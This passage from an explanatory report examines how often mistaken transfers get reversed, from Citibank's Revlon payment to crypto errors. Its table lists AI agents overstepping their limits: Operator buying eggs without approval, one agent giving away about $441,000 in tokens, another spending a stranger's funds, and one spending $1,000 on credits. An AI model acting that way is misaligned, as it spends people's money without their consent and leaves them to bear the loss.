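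Many banks can't tell whether the customer directed an agent's activity, so they may also have trouble counting agents' mistakes. When an agent uses the customer's own login, a transfer it makes by mistake looks much like one made by the customer.

### How far the famous cases can be trusted

These cases became famous mainly because the sums were huge or the stories were odd, so we can't use them to estimate how often people recover from mistakes. Gandel and Franklin found that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before. In a near miss, a bank processes the wrong amount but gets the money back. Banks don't have to report these events to regulators, and few people would have heard of the $81 trillion credit if someone hadn't shown the newspaper an internal account of it.

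Leaving out near misses makes recovery look rarer than it is, while leaving out mistakes that nobody ever notices makes it look more common. These large cases are also a poor guide to small losses, because Citibank could afford two years of litigation and The DAO's investors could get a whole network's attention, but someone whose agent wastes $400 can't expect either.

| Case | Error | Time to notice | Had value left? | What allowed reversal | Result |
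|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citibank and Revlon, 2020 | Repaid a whole loan instead of $7.8 million of interest | One day | Yes | Some lenders' consent, then an appeal ruling | About $385 million returned voluntarily; ruling in Citibank's favour on about $500 million more |
| Citigroup, 2024 | Credited $81 trillion instead of $280 | 90 minutes | No | Control of its own records | Fully reversed within hours |
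| Paxos, 2025 | Created $300 trillion of stablecoins | At most 22 minutes | No | Power to destroy its own tokens | Fully reversed |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Made over 4 million unintended trades | Within 45 minutes, after missed warnings | Not settled, but binding | Price rules that few of the trades met | Lost more than $460 million |
| The DAO, 2016 | Code flaw let an attacker take about $50 million | During the theft | Yes, but locked for about four weeks | A disputed rewrite of the ledger | Nearly 12 million ether moved to a refund contract, including rescued funds |
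| Operator, 2025 | Bought eggs without approval | By delivery | Yes | None | User bore the $31.43 cost |
| Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | Gave away tokens worth about $441,000 | Within three days | Yes | Only the recipient's consent | No right to recall the tokens |
| OpenAI test wallet, 2026 | Spent a stranger's test funds | About three months | Yes, but without market value | None on the blockchain | No market value to recover |
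| Self-refilling wallet, 2026 | Spent $1,000 on AI credits | Over a weekend | Yes | None | Owner accepted the cost |
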